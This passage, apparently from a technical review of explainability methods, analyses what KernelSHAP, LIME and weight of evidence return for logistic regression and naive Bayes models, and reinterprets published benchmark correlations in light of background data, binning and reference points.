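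If the log-odds are linear and the raw contributions start from zero, a user can make the SHAP values equal the raw contributions by giving KernelSHAP a single background row of zeros, as Captum does by default. The zeros must be in the units the model receives, so they represent the average person on standardised data and the newborn on unscaled data. The user still has to decide which comparison is useful. For a patient who wants to know why her risk differs from other people's, the centred contributions are probably more useful.

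### Rereading SHAP's low scores

The reference point can explain low scores on one-hot columns, as with the homeowner who gets a nonzero contribution for not renting. If a category covers a share p of the rows and its column has weight w, the centred contribution is w(1 − p) for people in the category and −wp for everyone else. The raw contributions are w and 0, which means that many columns tie at 0 in the ground truth but not in the SHAP values.

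This is enough to explain SHAP's lower scores, including the negative ones, on the datasets with categorical features in the first log-odds test. It doesn't explain why SHAP's average on those datasets fell almost to zero in the journal version, which described the same standardisation and encoding.

Adding up the scores of all columns for one categorical feature would remove many of the ties. It would also make the SHAP value more meaningful than the raw contribution. In any real row, exactly one of these columns is 1, so adding a constant to all their weights and subtracting it from the intercept doesn't change the prediction. The summed raw contribution is the weight of the person's own category, which changes with the constant. The summed SHAP value is that weight minus the average weight over the background data, so the constant cancels.

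Numerical columns should not have this problem. Standardising gives each column a mean of zero in the training data. If SHAP's background data have the same means, raw and centred contributions are equal, and SHAP's correlation should be 1. Yet Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues report correlations of 0.244 on Spambase and 0.898 on Banknote, where all features are numerical.

Feature selection cannot be the reason on Banknote. It has four features, so there are only 14 subsets besides the empty and the full one, and all of them fit into a budget of 5,000. KernelSHAP keeps all four features under either default. The same applies to Haberman, Iris and Pima Indians, which have three, four and eight features.

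On Spambase, the older default could have dropped some of the 58 features. But assuming the remaining features were in the right order, the correlation could have fallen as low as 0.244 only if the default had kept just one or two of them.

The scores under other scalings point to the background data instead. These are the correlations for logistic regression on the six numerical datasets, with the ground truth measured from each column's mean, minimum or median, depending on the scaling:

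| Dataset | SHAP: mean | SHAP: minimum | SHAP: median | LPI: mean | LPI: minimum | LPI: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.898 | 0.708 | 0.924 | 0.778 | 0.684 | 0.790 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.833 | 0.665 | 0.977 | 0.803 | 0.640 | 0.756 |
| Haberman | 0.377 | 0.360 | 0.961 | 0.708 | −0.319 | 0.292 |
| Iris | 0.792 | 0.135 | 0.736 | 0.848 | 0.059 | 0.424 |
| Pima Indians | 0.856 | 0.554 | 0.985 | 0.593 | 0.372 | 0.481 |
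| Spambase | 0.244 | 0.883 | 0.967 | 0.552 | −0.265 | 0.024 |

SHAP agrees best with contributions measured from the median on every dataset except Iris. In Spambase, most columns record how often a certain word appears in an email, and most emails don't contain most of the words, so the median and the minimum are both zero. SHAP scores well there when contributions are measured from either of these, and badly when they are measured from the mean. On Haberman, where the minimum and the median differ, SHAP scores well only with the median. LPI, which measures from the mean by construction, shows nearly the opposite pattern on these two datasets.

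The simplest explanation is still that SHAP's background data were close to the column medians, for example a single row of medians. A small random sample could have a similar effect on skewed columns. If a word appears in 5% of emails, a random sample of ten emails has a 60% chance of not containing it, in which case SHAP measures that word's effect from zero.

This would also rule out feature selection as the main cause on Spambase. Scaling the columns hardly changes the SHAP values of a logistic regression, so the software should drop roughly the same features each time, but the correlation reaches 0.967 with robust scaling.

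The journal version points in the same direction, though less strongly. Rahnama and colleagues found that SHAP's average on logistic regression over all twenty datasets rose from 0.212 with standardised columns to 0.298 with robust scaling, while LIME's fell from 0.258 to 0.192. SHAP's average on their linear regressions is similarly puzzling, at 0.92 rather than 1. Eighteen of those twenty datasets have at most eleven features, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate every feature subset within its budget. Unless they used a non-default setting, the most plausible cause is again a background with different means from the training data.

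But background data can't explain all of the low scores. LPI's reference point should match the ground truth on standardised columns, yet LPI scores only 0.552 on Spambase and 0.778 on Banknote. As with linear regression, another mismatch seems to have affected LPI, and it may have affected SHAP too.

The README for the public code of Rahnama's *Can Local Additive Explanations Explain Linear Additive Models?* gives the order in which to run the scripts. Neither the README nor either version of the study specifies the background data or the feature selection setting. The script get_all_explanations.py produces the explanations for the two classifiers, and rerunning it on Haberman with the full training data as background would be a quick check. With three standardised features, KernelSHAP should then reproduce the order of the raw contributions exactly. If the correlation stayed near 0.377,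 the fault would have to lie elsewhere in the experiment.

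## Naive Bayes: exact Shapley values against weights of evidence and KernelSHAP

The derivation for additive functions also covers naive Bayes, whose log-odds are a sum of one log likelihood ratio per feature. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, worked out the resulting formula and compared its scores with the weight of evidence, an older measure of feature importance, and with KernelSHAP on ten datasets.

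### The formula

Lemaire and colleagues use a weighted version of naive Bayes from a program called Khiops. The program cuts each numerical feature into intervals, merges similar categories and drops uninformative features. It then gives each remaining feature a weight w_j between 0 and 1, which multiplies the feature's log likelihood ratio. (A logistic regression weight multiplies the feature's value instead.) The log-odds are

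log (P(1) / P(0)) + Σ_j w_j L_j(x_j), where L_j(x_j) = log (P(x_j given 1) / P(x_j given 0))

Ordinary naive Bayes is the case where every weight is 1.

The steps are the same as for logistic regression, with w_j L_j(x_j) in place of w_j x_j. The Shapley value is again the centred contribution, measured from the feature's average over the data:

φ_j = w_j × (L_j(x_j) − average of L_j)

Computing it takes only a table of how often each interval or category occurs in each class.

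In the earlier homeowner example, 60% of class 1 and 20% of class 0 own a home, so owning one contributes 1.10 and not owning one contributes −0.69. If the classes are equally common, 40% of all people are owners, and the average contribution is 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.02. Subtracting this average gives Shapley values of 1.08 and −0.72, almost the same as the raw contributions. If only 10% of people belong to class 1, the average falls to −0.26 and the Shapley values become 1.36 and −0.43. Unlike the raw contributions, the Shapley values therefore depend on how common each class is.

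### Weight of evidence

Long before SHAP existed, statisticians used the raw contribution of naive Bayes under the name *weight of evidence*. It is the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credit I. J. Good with popularising it from 1950. In their example, a fever doubles a patient's odds of having flu, so its weight of evidence is log 2, or 0.69. By Bayes' theorem, this means a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it. The weight of evidence is therefore the log likelihood ratio, which Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used as ground truth for naive Bayes.

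A weight of evidence of zero means that the feature value is equally likely in both classes. Naive Bayes therefore has a more natural zero point than logistic regression, where the zero point of the raw contributions depends on how the researcher scaled the columns.

Lemaire and colleagues explain the different reference points by whether each measure averages before or after taking the logarithm. Summing a feature's likelihoods over all its possible values removes it from naive Bayes. The sum is 1 in each class, so the removed feature contributes log (1/1) = 0, which is the reference for the weight of evidence. The Shapley value instead averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and that average is generally not zero.

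The natural zero also allows a scale for the strength of evidence. In a tutorial for their users, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues call a weight of evidence below 1.15 (a likelihood ratio of about 3) not worth mentioning, one from 1.15 to 2.3 substantial, and one above 4.61 (a ratio of 100) decisive. These labels don't carry over to Shapley values. When class 1 is rare, owning a home has a Shapley value of 1.36, which would count as substantial, but its weight of evidence is 1.10 (a ratio of 3), which is not worth mentioning on this scale.

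### Independent within a class, but not overall

Lemaire and colleagues first write v(S) as a conditional expectation, in which the known features affect the likely values of the unknown ones, but then average each unknown feature over the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. Their formula is therefore exact for the marginal value function. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, the follow-up paper by Lemaire and Clérot (2026), specifies that the average is over each feature's own distribution in the training sample.

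The marginal and conditional value functions would give the same Shapley values if the features were independent overall, but naive Bayes assumes independence only within each class. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and each of two symptoms occurs in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Someone with the first symptom is probably sick, so they have an 82% chance of having the second, compared with 50% for patients in general. For a patient with the first symptom but not the second, the marginal Shapley values are 2.20 and −2.20, and the conditional values are 3.60 and −3.60.

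In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that conditional Shapley values are hard to compute for data that follow a naive Bayes distribution, which they call the simplest probabilistic model that doesn't assume independent features.

The log-odds of a fitted naive Bayes model are a sum even if the real features are strongly correlated, and the marginal Shapley values follow from that sum alone. Lemaire and colleagues stress that their derivation requires independence within each class, and they expect feature selection to leave only weakly correlated features. Independence matters for how well naive Bayes predicts, but deriving the marginal Shapley values doesn't require it.

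When there are more than two classes, Lemaire and colleagues compare each class with all the others merged into one. The formula then also requires the features to be independent within the merged class, an assumption that Lemaire and Clérot state explicitly. Features that are independent within each original class are generally dependent in the merged class, just as the two symptoms are dependent among patients as a whole.

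### Shapley values and weights of evidence on ten datasets

For each of ten public two-class datasets, Lemaire and colleagues trained one classifier on all the rows and used it for every comparison, so differences between the scores come only from the methods.

For each instance, they calculated the Kendall correlation between its Shapley values and its weights of evidence, then averaged the correlations over the dataset. They made the comparison with KernelSHAP on *global* importances, which are each feature's average absolute Shapley value over many instances. For this comparison they report Kendall's correlation and Pearson's, which measures how close two sets of scores are to a straight-line relationship.

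| Dataset | Features kept | Share of larger class | Weight of evidence: Kendall, per instance | KernelSHAP: Kendall, global | KernelSHAP: Pearson, global | KernelSHAP background rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 20 | 50% | 0.992 | 0.705 | 0.903 | 200 of 7,400 |
| Crx | 7 | 56% | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.995 | all 690 |
| Ionosphere | 9 | 64% | 0.821 | 0.889 | 0.997 | all 351 |
| Spam | 29 | 65% | 0.901 | 0.768 | 0.883 | 200 of 4,307 |
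| Tictactoe | 5 | 65% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | all 958 |
| German | 9 | 70% | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.997 | all 1,000 |
| Telco | 10 | 73% | 0.921 | 0.733 | 0.963 | 1,000 of 7,043 |
| Adult | 13 | 76% | 0.859 | 0.769 | 0.837 | 1,000 of 48,842 |
| KRFCC | 3 | 94% | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.999 | all 858 |
| Breast | 8 | 94% | 0.922 | 0.857 | 0.991 | all 699 |

The Shapley values and the weights of evidence rank the features similarly on every dataset. On Ionosphere, which has the lowest correlation, they put only about 9% of feature pairs in opposite order, assuming no ties.

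Lemaire and colleagues suggest two reasons for the agreement. First, both scores contain the factor w_j, so a feature with a weight of 1 will usually have a larger score on either measure than one with a weight of 0.1. Second, the average contributions, which are the only difference between the two scores, may be small or roughly the same for every feature. They leave open how much each reason matters. Repeating the comparison with every weight set to 1 would help separate the two effects.

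Class balance probably affects the size of the average contributions. A feature's average log likelihood ratio can't be negative among class 1 rows or positive among class 0 rows. When the classes are equally common, these two averages tend to cancel, as in the homeowner example. The two most balanced datasets, Twonorm and Crx, have very high correlations, but so does KRFCC, which has 94% of its rows in one class. This may be because KRFCC has only three features to rank.

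The agreement might be weaker if the features were ranked by absolute value, as in the log-odds tests. Lemaire and colleagues don't mention taking absolute values, so their rankings seem to run from the most positive score to the most negative. When features have the same average contribution, their Shapley values preserve this signed ranking but not always the ranking by absolute value. For example, if two features have raw contributions of 1.0 and −1.1, and both average −0.2 over the data, their Shapley values are 1.2 and −0.9. The first feature still has the higher score, but its absolute value is now the larger of the two.

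It is also unclear how much the agreement varies between instances. The published standard deviation for Twonorm is 0.00009. But with 20 features, one pair in the wrong order lowers Kendall's correlation by 0.0105, so correlations that average 0.992 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.004. The published number may be a variance or a standard error.

### What a fixed shift preserves

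The follow-up paper turns the relationship between the two scores into a theorem about distances. Lemaire and Clérot write each Shapley value as

φ_j = w_j L_j(x_j) − μ_j

where μ_j is the feature's average contribution, which is the same for every instance. When one instance's Shapley values are subtracted from another's, μ_j cancels. The distance between two instances is therefore the same whether one uses their Shapley values or their raw contributions.

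For any one feature, both measures also put the instances in the same order. If owning a home contributes 1.79 more than not owning one, an owner's Shapley value for that feature is also 1.79 higher than a non-owner's.

The features of one instance can still change order under the theorem, because each feature has its own shift. Suppose two features contribute 1.0 and 0.8 to a prediction, and their average contributions over the data are 0.5 and 0.1. Their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.7, so the second feature ranks first. In a signed ranking, two features switch order only if the gap between their averages is larger than the gap between their raw contributions and in the same direction, so features with very different contributions are less likely to switch.

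Lemaire and Clérot also tested the distance by classifying each instance according to its nearest neighbour. Over twelve datasets, the average accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 82.6% and 82.3% for two distances based on separate class likelihoods. None of the differences was statistically significant at the 1% level. The experiment can't show whether Shapley values are better or worse than weights of evidence, because both give the same distances and therefore the same neighbours.

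In slides for a talk on the 2023 paper, Lemaire and colleagues advise users to choose whichever reference they prefer. That is reasonable as long as the user knows what each one measures. The weight of evidence shows which class a feature value favours, and the Shapley value shows whether that feature value favours class 1 more or less than the feature's values do on average.

### The comparison with KernelSHAP

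Only the comparison with KernelSHAP tests an explainer that treats the classifier as a black box. The scales also differ, because Lemaire and colleagues gave KernelSHAP the predicted probabilities, while their formula explains the log-odds. Even so, Kendall's correlation between the two methods ranges from 0.71 to 1.00, and Pearson's from 0.84 to 1.00.

KernelSHAP was far slower than the formula. On Crx, it took 12 seconds to explain one instance with all 690 rows as background data, or more than two hours for the whole dataset. The formula took less than 10 seconds to compute Shapley values for all 48,842 rows of Adult. Lemaire and colleagues limited KernelSHAP to two hours per dataset by explaining at most 1,000 instances and, on the larger datasets, using only some rows as background.

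The four datasets with reduced backgrounds (Twonorm, Spam, Telco and Adult) have the four lowest correlations on both measures. They also have the most features, so the low correlations might be due to the smaller backgrounds or to the larger number of feature subsets that KernelSHAP had to sample from. KernelSHAP's default at the time would also have dropped features on Twonorm and Spam, unless Lemaire and colleagues turned feature selection off.

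The Pearson correlation of only 0.84 is more likely to result from the change from log-odds to probabilities than from the use of 1,000 instances. Lemaire and colleagues warn that KernelSHAP's importances may be unreliable on datasets as large as Adult, where 1,000 instances are a small share of the total. But the precision of an average depends mainly on the number of instances sampled, not on their share of the dataset, and a random sample of 1,000 is normally enough to estimate an average to within a few percent.

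Twonorm's low Kendall correlation is less worrying than it looks because the 20 features in this artificial dataset are equally informative by design, so their true importances are almost tied. Lemaire and colleagues also attribute the low correlation to features with very similar Shapley values, whose ranks can change with tiny errors.

A high global correlation can also hide large errors in individual explanations. Suppose the true absolute scores of two features are (4, 1) for one instance and (1, 3) for another, and an explainer returns (1, 3) and (4, 1). It ranks the features wrongly both times, but the true and returned scores both average (2.5, 2), so the global importances match perfectly. Taking absolute values also hides wrong signs. The results are good evidence that KernelSHAP finds the features that matter most across a dataset, but they don't show how well it explains a single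 naive Bayes prediction.

### A feature can matter where its slope is zero

A Gaussian example shows why naive Bayes can be a harder test than logistic regression for explainers that fit a linear model. Suppose the two classes are equally common and one feature has a mean of 0 in both. Its variance is 1 in class 0 and 4 in class 1. The Gaussian formula for the log likelihood ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also derive, gives a raw contribution of

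log (1/2) + x²/2 − x²/8 = −0.69 + 0.375x²

The average of x² over both classes is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so the average contribution is −0.69 + 0.375 × 2.5 = 0.24. Subtracting this average from the contribution gives the Shapley value, 0.375x² − 0.94. Both curves have slope 0.75x.

| x | Raw contribution | Shapley value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.81 | 0.56 | −1.50 |
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.32 | −0.56 | 0.75 |
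| 1.5 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.50 |

A value of 0 is twice as likely under class 0, whose distribution is narrower, so it lowers the probability of class 1 from 1/2 to 1/3. But the slope there is zero, so an explainer that fits a straight line close to this point would assign the feature no effect. At x = 1.5, the two definitions of the true effect give it opposite signs.

In logistic regression, multiplying a slope by the feature's distance from its mean gives the feature's centred contribution. In this naive Bayes example, the same calculation gives 0 at x = 0 and 3.0 at x = 2, but the Shapley values are −0.94 and 0.56.

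LIME's default binning solves part of the problem. The quartiles of this feature are about −0.92, 0 and 0.92. If LIME's generated rows resemble the data within each bin, the feature scores about −1.1 in the two inner bins and about +1.1 in the two outer ones, so the score at x = 0 is quite good. At x = 1, however, the raw contribution and the Shapley value are both negative, while LIME's score is positive because the outer bin also contains much larger values of x, which raise its average.

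KernelSHAP can recover the curve exactly if its background data represent both classes. With a single background row at the feature's mean, it returns 0.375x², which is 0 at x = 0 and never negative.

Naive Bayes is harder to approximate than logistic regression only because of the unequal variances. In the first log-odds test, LIME scored lower on naive Bayes than on logistic regression on the purely numerical datasets, but the problems with that experiment make this weak evidence.

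A surrogate model that makes the same assumptions as the classifier avoids the difficulty. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 rows and treated it as a black box. They fitted a second Gaussian naive Bayes model to its predictions on other rows and used this model to estimate the weights of evidence. The estimates became more accurate with more rows and less accurate with more features. They caution that the results may differ for other kinds of models, since here the surrogate and the black box make the same assumptions.

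## What LIME returns when the true function is linear

The log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and LIME's scores for linear functions have a known formula. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived one for a simplified version of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*, and later that year they extended the analysis to the default version for tabular data. The formula lets us separate what LIME estimates from how accurately it does so.

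### The formula for the default settings

Suppose the function has weights w_j and LIME cuts each feature into p bins. As the number of generated rows grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

β_j = w_j × (m_in − m_out)

Here m_in is the feature's average over generated rows in the same bin as the instance, and m_out is its average over the other p − 1 bins. LIME's score is therefore the weight times m_in − m_out.

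The result depends on four assumptions:

- All features are numerical, and LIME keeps every one of them.
- The linear fit has no ridge penalty.
- The function is bounded over the range of the training data, which is always true of a linear function.
- The instance lies within that range.

The formula follows from how LIME generates and weights its rows. LIME draws each feature independently, and a row's weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the features stay independent after weighting. The regression can therefore treat each feature separately, and the coefficient of a binary variable is the average output when the variable is 1 minus the average output when it is 0.

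The same reasoning applies to any function that is a sum of one term per feature, including the log-odds of naive Bayes. For each feature, LIME returns the difference between the term's average inside the bin and its average outside. A feature that the function doesn't use gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. Correlations in the training data don't affect any of the scores.

The theorem also gives a number of rows that guarantees a chosen accuracy, but it is far too large to be useful. With ten features and four bins it exceeds 10^16, whereas LIME's default is 5,000. In simulations, however, Garreau and von Luxburg explained linear functions of ten and twenty features 100 times each with 5,000 rows, and the coefficients clustered around the predicted values.

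### One feature in quartile bins

A feature with a standard normal distribution has quartiles at −0.674, 0 and 0.674, and its averages in the four bins are −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. For a value between 0 and 0.674, the average inside the bin is 0.32 and the average outside is −0.11, so LIME returns 0.43w. For a value above 0.674, the averages are 1.27 and −0.42, so LIME returns 1.69w.

| Feature value | Raw contribution | LIME's score |
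|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01w | 0.43w |
| 0.67 | 0.67w | 0.43w |
| 0.68 | 0.68w | 1.69w |
| 3.00 | 3.00w | 1.69w |

Between 0.67 and 0.68, the raw contribution hardly changes, but LIME's score almost quadruples. Between 0.68 and 3, the raw contribution more than quadruples and LIME's score stays the same. (The package draws values from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, which shifts the averages a little. The scores it returns are closer to 0.44w and 1.84w.)

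These jumps can put features in the wrong order. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.70, and another has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.66. Their raw contributions are 0.70 and 1.32, but their LIME scores are 1.69 and 0.87. With more rows, LIME would only return this wrong order more consistently.

LIME does better when its scores for a single feature are compared across many instances. In this example, those scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the raw contributions, because the bins preserve most of the difference between high and low values.

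Binning also affects the prediction of LIME's linear model, which the package reports alongside the scores. For a linear function, this prediction is the average output over the instance's bins, not the output for the instance itself. In their earlier paper, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the difference between the two generally doesn't shrink to zero as the number of rows grows.

### A coarse version of the centred contribution

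If every bin contains the same share of the data, the gap simplifies to

m_in − m_out = p / (p − 1) × (m_in − m)

where m is the feature's overall mean. With four bins, LIME's score is therefore 4/3 of the average centred contribution in the bin. KernelSHAP returns the exact centred contribution for the same function. LIME differs in that it replaces the instance's value with a bin average and compares it only with the other bins.

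The factor of 4/3 doesn't change the ranking of numerical features, because it is the same for all of them. For categorical features, the factor depends on how common the instance's category is. If a share q of the rows has that category, LIME's score is 1 / (1 − q) times the centred contribution. The theorem covers only numerical features, but the same reasoning applies to categorical ones because LIME also draws categories independently.

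In the heart disease example, 80% of people don't smoke and smoking has a weight of 1.5. A non-smoker's centred contribution is −0.3, but LIME returns −1.5 because it compares her only with smokers, while SHAP compares her with everyone. LIME therefore exaggerates common categories relative to numerical features, at least by the standard of centred contributions. The same happens with a numerical column if more than three quarters of its values are zero. Its quartiles are all zero, so LIME has only two bins, one for zero and one for everything above it.

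The formula also helps explain LIME's fall under min-max scaling in the first log-odds test. Shifting a column moves both averages equally, and changing its units changes the weight and the gap between them in opposite directions. Neither changes LIME's score if the fitted model stays the same, so most of the fall must come from a change in the ground truth.

### Coefficients that vanish

If a feature's mean inside the instance's bin equals its mean outside, LIME gives the feature a score of zero, however large its weight. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear function of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance near the middle on all of them. The features got clearly nonzero scores with four bins, but all ten scores were close to zero with five, although the function and the instance were the same.

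With five bins, the middle one runs from −2 to 2 and averages 0. The other four bins are symmetric around 0, so they also average 0, and a value in the middle bin gets a score of 0. With four bins, there is no middle bin. A value just above 0 falls into the bin from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5, so the value's score is 4/3 × 2.5w, or 3.33w.

Garreau and von Luxburg consider this undesirable because a change in the binning shouldn't erase a meaningful feature. The criticism is fair if the scores are meant to measure sensitivity, since the output changes as quickly in the middle of the range as anywhere else. However, the zeros are better estimates of centred contributions than the scores they replaced. For values between −2 and 2, the centred contribution lies between −2w and 2w, so a score of 3.33w is too large for all of them.

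An even number of bins doesn't prevent the problem when a feature is skewed. Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones. If the mean is 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0.69 to 1.39 and its average is exactly 1. The formula then gives a score of zero to a quarter of all instances under the default four bins. (The package's way of drawing values changes this to about −0.09w.)

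### What the bandwidth does

The formula for the default settings doesn't include the kernel width, or bandwidth. LIME measures similarity by counting matching bins, so for any one feature, all rows outside the instance's bin have their weights multiplied by the same factor. When the function is a sum of one term per feature, changing that factor doesn't change the average of the feature's term over those rows, so bandwidth affects only the sampling noise and the influence of the ridge penalty.

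Garreau and von Luxburg also write that every coefficient goes to zero as the bandwidth goes to zero, which contradicts their formula for linear functions. In practice, the ridge penalty can drive the coefficients to zero as the bandwidth shrinks.

In the simplified LIME of *Explaining the Explainer*, bandwidth matters a great deal. There, a row's weight depends on its actual distance from the instance:

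exp (−distance² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg also assume that LIME draws every feature from a normal distribution with the same variance, and they again leave out the ridge penalty. Each coefficient is still the weight times the gap between two means, but these are now weighted means in which nearby rows count more.

One test applied LIME to the function 10x_1 − 10x_2, with eight other features that had no effect. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME's coefficients for x_1 and x_2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were zero. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x_2 was also zero.

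A standard normal feature with a value of 0.5 shows how this can happen. The instance's bin runs from 0 to 0.674. At a very large bandwidth, the score is 0.43w. As the bandwidth shrinks, rows near 0.5 count for more. Because 0.5 is closer to the bin's upper edge than to its lower one, a growing share of the weight outside the bin falls on rows just above it. The score reaches zero at a bandwidth of about 0.70, where the means inside and outside the bin are equal, and at 0.3 it is −0.27w, which has the wrong sign.

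Garreau and von Luxburg describe the coefficients as proportional to the function's slopes, but each feature has its own constant of proportionality, which depends on the instance's bin. The slopes of 10 and −10 are equally steep, yet the resulting coefficients differ by a factor of almost three. Proportionality ensures that unused features get a coefficient of zero, but not that the other features are ranked correctly. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying too much on the size of the coefficients.

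*Regional Explanations* (2026) lists three weaknesses of LIME: it ignores dependence between features when it generates rows, its kernel width is hard to choose, and its results vary between runs. With the default settings, only the variation between runs is a problem for the log-odds of logistic regression and naive Bayes. For functions with interactions, the kernel width can also matter in the default version. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regression trained on wine data, changing LIME's kernel width reversed the sign of one feature's score.

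### Switching binning off

With binning off, LIME fits a linear model to standardised feature values, so its model has the same form as a linear true function. The LIME coefficient of feature j is w_j × σ_j for every instance, where w_j is the feature's weight in the true function and σ_j is the feature's standard deviation.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, for any function, a version of LIME without binning has the same expected coefficients as SmoothGrad if it draws rows from a normal distribution around the instance. SmoothGrad averages the function's gradient over that distribution. A linear function's gradient is constant and consists of its weights, so LIME's expected coefficients equal those weights.

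Such slopes have to be converted into raw contributions, as Carmichael and Scheirer did in their test. They criticise earlier studies for treating the unconverted coefficients of a linear regression as the true contributions when evaluating LIME and SHAP.

The table uses the 50-year-old non-smoker from the heart disease example, who exercises five hours a week. The assumed standard deviations are 12 years for age, 2 hours for exercise and 0.4 for the 0/1 smoking column, and age and exercise are assumed to be normally distributed.

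| Feature | Raw contribution | Centred contribution | LIME with binning | LIME without binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Weekly hours of exercise | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.17 | −0.4 |
| Smoker | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.6 |

None of these columns contains an estimation error. Smoking has a negative score with binning because not smoking lowers this patient's risk, and a positive score without binning because smoking would raise it.

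### How much LIME changes between runs

LIME generates its rows at random, so with binning on, two runs on the same instance give slightly different scores even when the function is linear. The 0/1 variables don't record where a value lies within its bin, so the part of the output that depends on that position acts as noise in the regression. For ten independent standard normal features with weights of 1, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.09 with 5,000 rows, which is small relative to a score of 1.69 but not to one of 0.43. With binning off, the linear model fits the function perfectly, and the variation between runs almost disappears.

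For a more complex model, LIME is noisy even without binning. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this noise while testing how explanations change when one feature is made coarser. The classifier was a random forest of 200 trees that used 12 census features from the Adult data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the forest, Patel rounded each person's age to the midpoint of a bin before passing it to the forest. There were three, five or ten bins, which either had equal widths or held equal numbers of people.

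He explained the predicted probabilities for the same 120 people in every condition. KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets, 40 background rows and three runs per person. LIME used 5,000 rows and five runs. He turned off LIME's own binning because it would have binned age in the control condition too.

Patel also reran each explainer on the original ages with different random seeds. The explainer's *noise floor* is the typical change in the age score between these runs. The table shows the median change caused by rounding age divided by this noise floor, so a ratio above 1 means that rounding changed the score more than a rerun did.

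| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.43 | 3.23 |
| 5, equal width | 9.06 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.43 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal share | 17.02 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal share | 9.89 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal share | 2.38 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. For the same person, the standard deviation of LIME's scores between runs was also 2.5 to 4.6 times that of KernelSHAP's. Rounding could still have affected LIME where the change was smaller than the noise floor. Patel compared the original and rounded ages using the same random rows, which removes much of the noise from that comparison, whereas the noise floor comes from different rows.

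The feature rankings were more stable than the scores. Between two runs on the original ages, the median Spearman correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the same three features typically ranked highest. Rounding age changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the people.

LIME's smaller response is weak evidence that it is more robust. Patel proves that running KernelSHAP on the forest with rounded ages gives the same result as rounding the ages of both the instance and the background data and then explaining the original forest. With three bins of equal width, everyone under 41.3 gets an age of 29.2. If the forest were linear in age, rounding would lower the contribution of a 40-year-old's age by 10.8 times the weight, and KernelSHAP would correctly report this. LIME's fitted slope averages over the steps between bins and would change far less.

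Patel suggests a similar explanation, and also that noise may hide some of LIME's response, but says his experiment can't distinguish between the two. The two explainers ranked in the same order on a second forest trained on binned ages. The study covers only one feature of one dataset, and it measures stability rather than accuracy because a random forest has no known true contributions to compare with.

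### Definition, settings and noise

When the log-odds are linear, LIME disagrees with the ground truth for three reasons. The first is that LIME defines effects differently. It measures them relative to the rest of the data instead of zero, inflates common categories, and returns slopes when binning is off. Adding rows will not remove these differences, but converting the scores or choosing a matching ground truth will. The second reason is LIME's settings, mainly the number of bins and the default limit of ten features. The third is sampling noise, which explains only the variation between runs.

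Quartile binning can distort LIME's ranking of features. Suppose a table has many independent standard normal features with equal weights. In a typical row, about half of the features fall in the two inner bins and the rest in the two outer bins. Without noise, LIME scores would all have the same absolute value within the inner group, and a larger shared absolute value within the outer group. LIME's estimates can therefore separate the two groups, but noise determines the order within each. The expected Spearman correlation between the absolute LIME scores and the absolute raw contributions is then about 0.75. Centring the contributions would not change this, because the features already have mean zero.

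In the log-odds tests, LIME averaged 0.75 and 0.84 for logistic regression on the six purely numerical datasets. If those tests used the default binning, a correctly working LIME would score roughly in this range. But real features have unequal weights, which makes them easier to rank, so binning may not account for the whole shortfall.

More rows would hardly help in the example, because the true scores within each half are tied, so even tiny errors put them in a random order. LIME's documentation lists a setting that uses ten bins instead of four, which would raise the correlation from 0.75 to about 0.96 if there were enough rows to tell the bins apart.

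## Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds

The formulas for what LIME and KernelSHAP return on a logistic regression or naive Bayes model hold only if the explainer receives the log-odds. Most users give it the predicted probability, which is not a sum of one term per feature. An explanation can therefore be exactly correct for the probability and still differ from the feature contributions in the fitted model.

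### What the packages explain by default

LIME is stricter than SHAP. In its default classification mode, *lime tabular* stops with an error if the model function returns a single number per row. If the function returns one number per class and these don't add up to 1, the code continues but prints a warning that the outputs should be probabilities, "Not log probabilities". To explain log-odds, a user has to switch to regression mode, where, according to LIME's documentation, the function can return any prediction.

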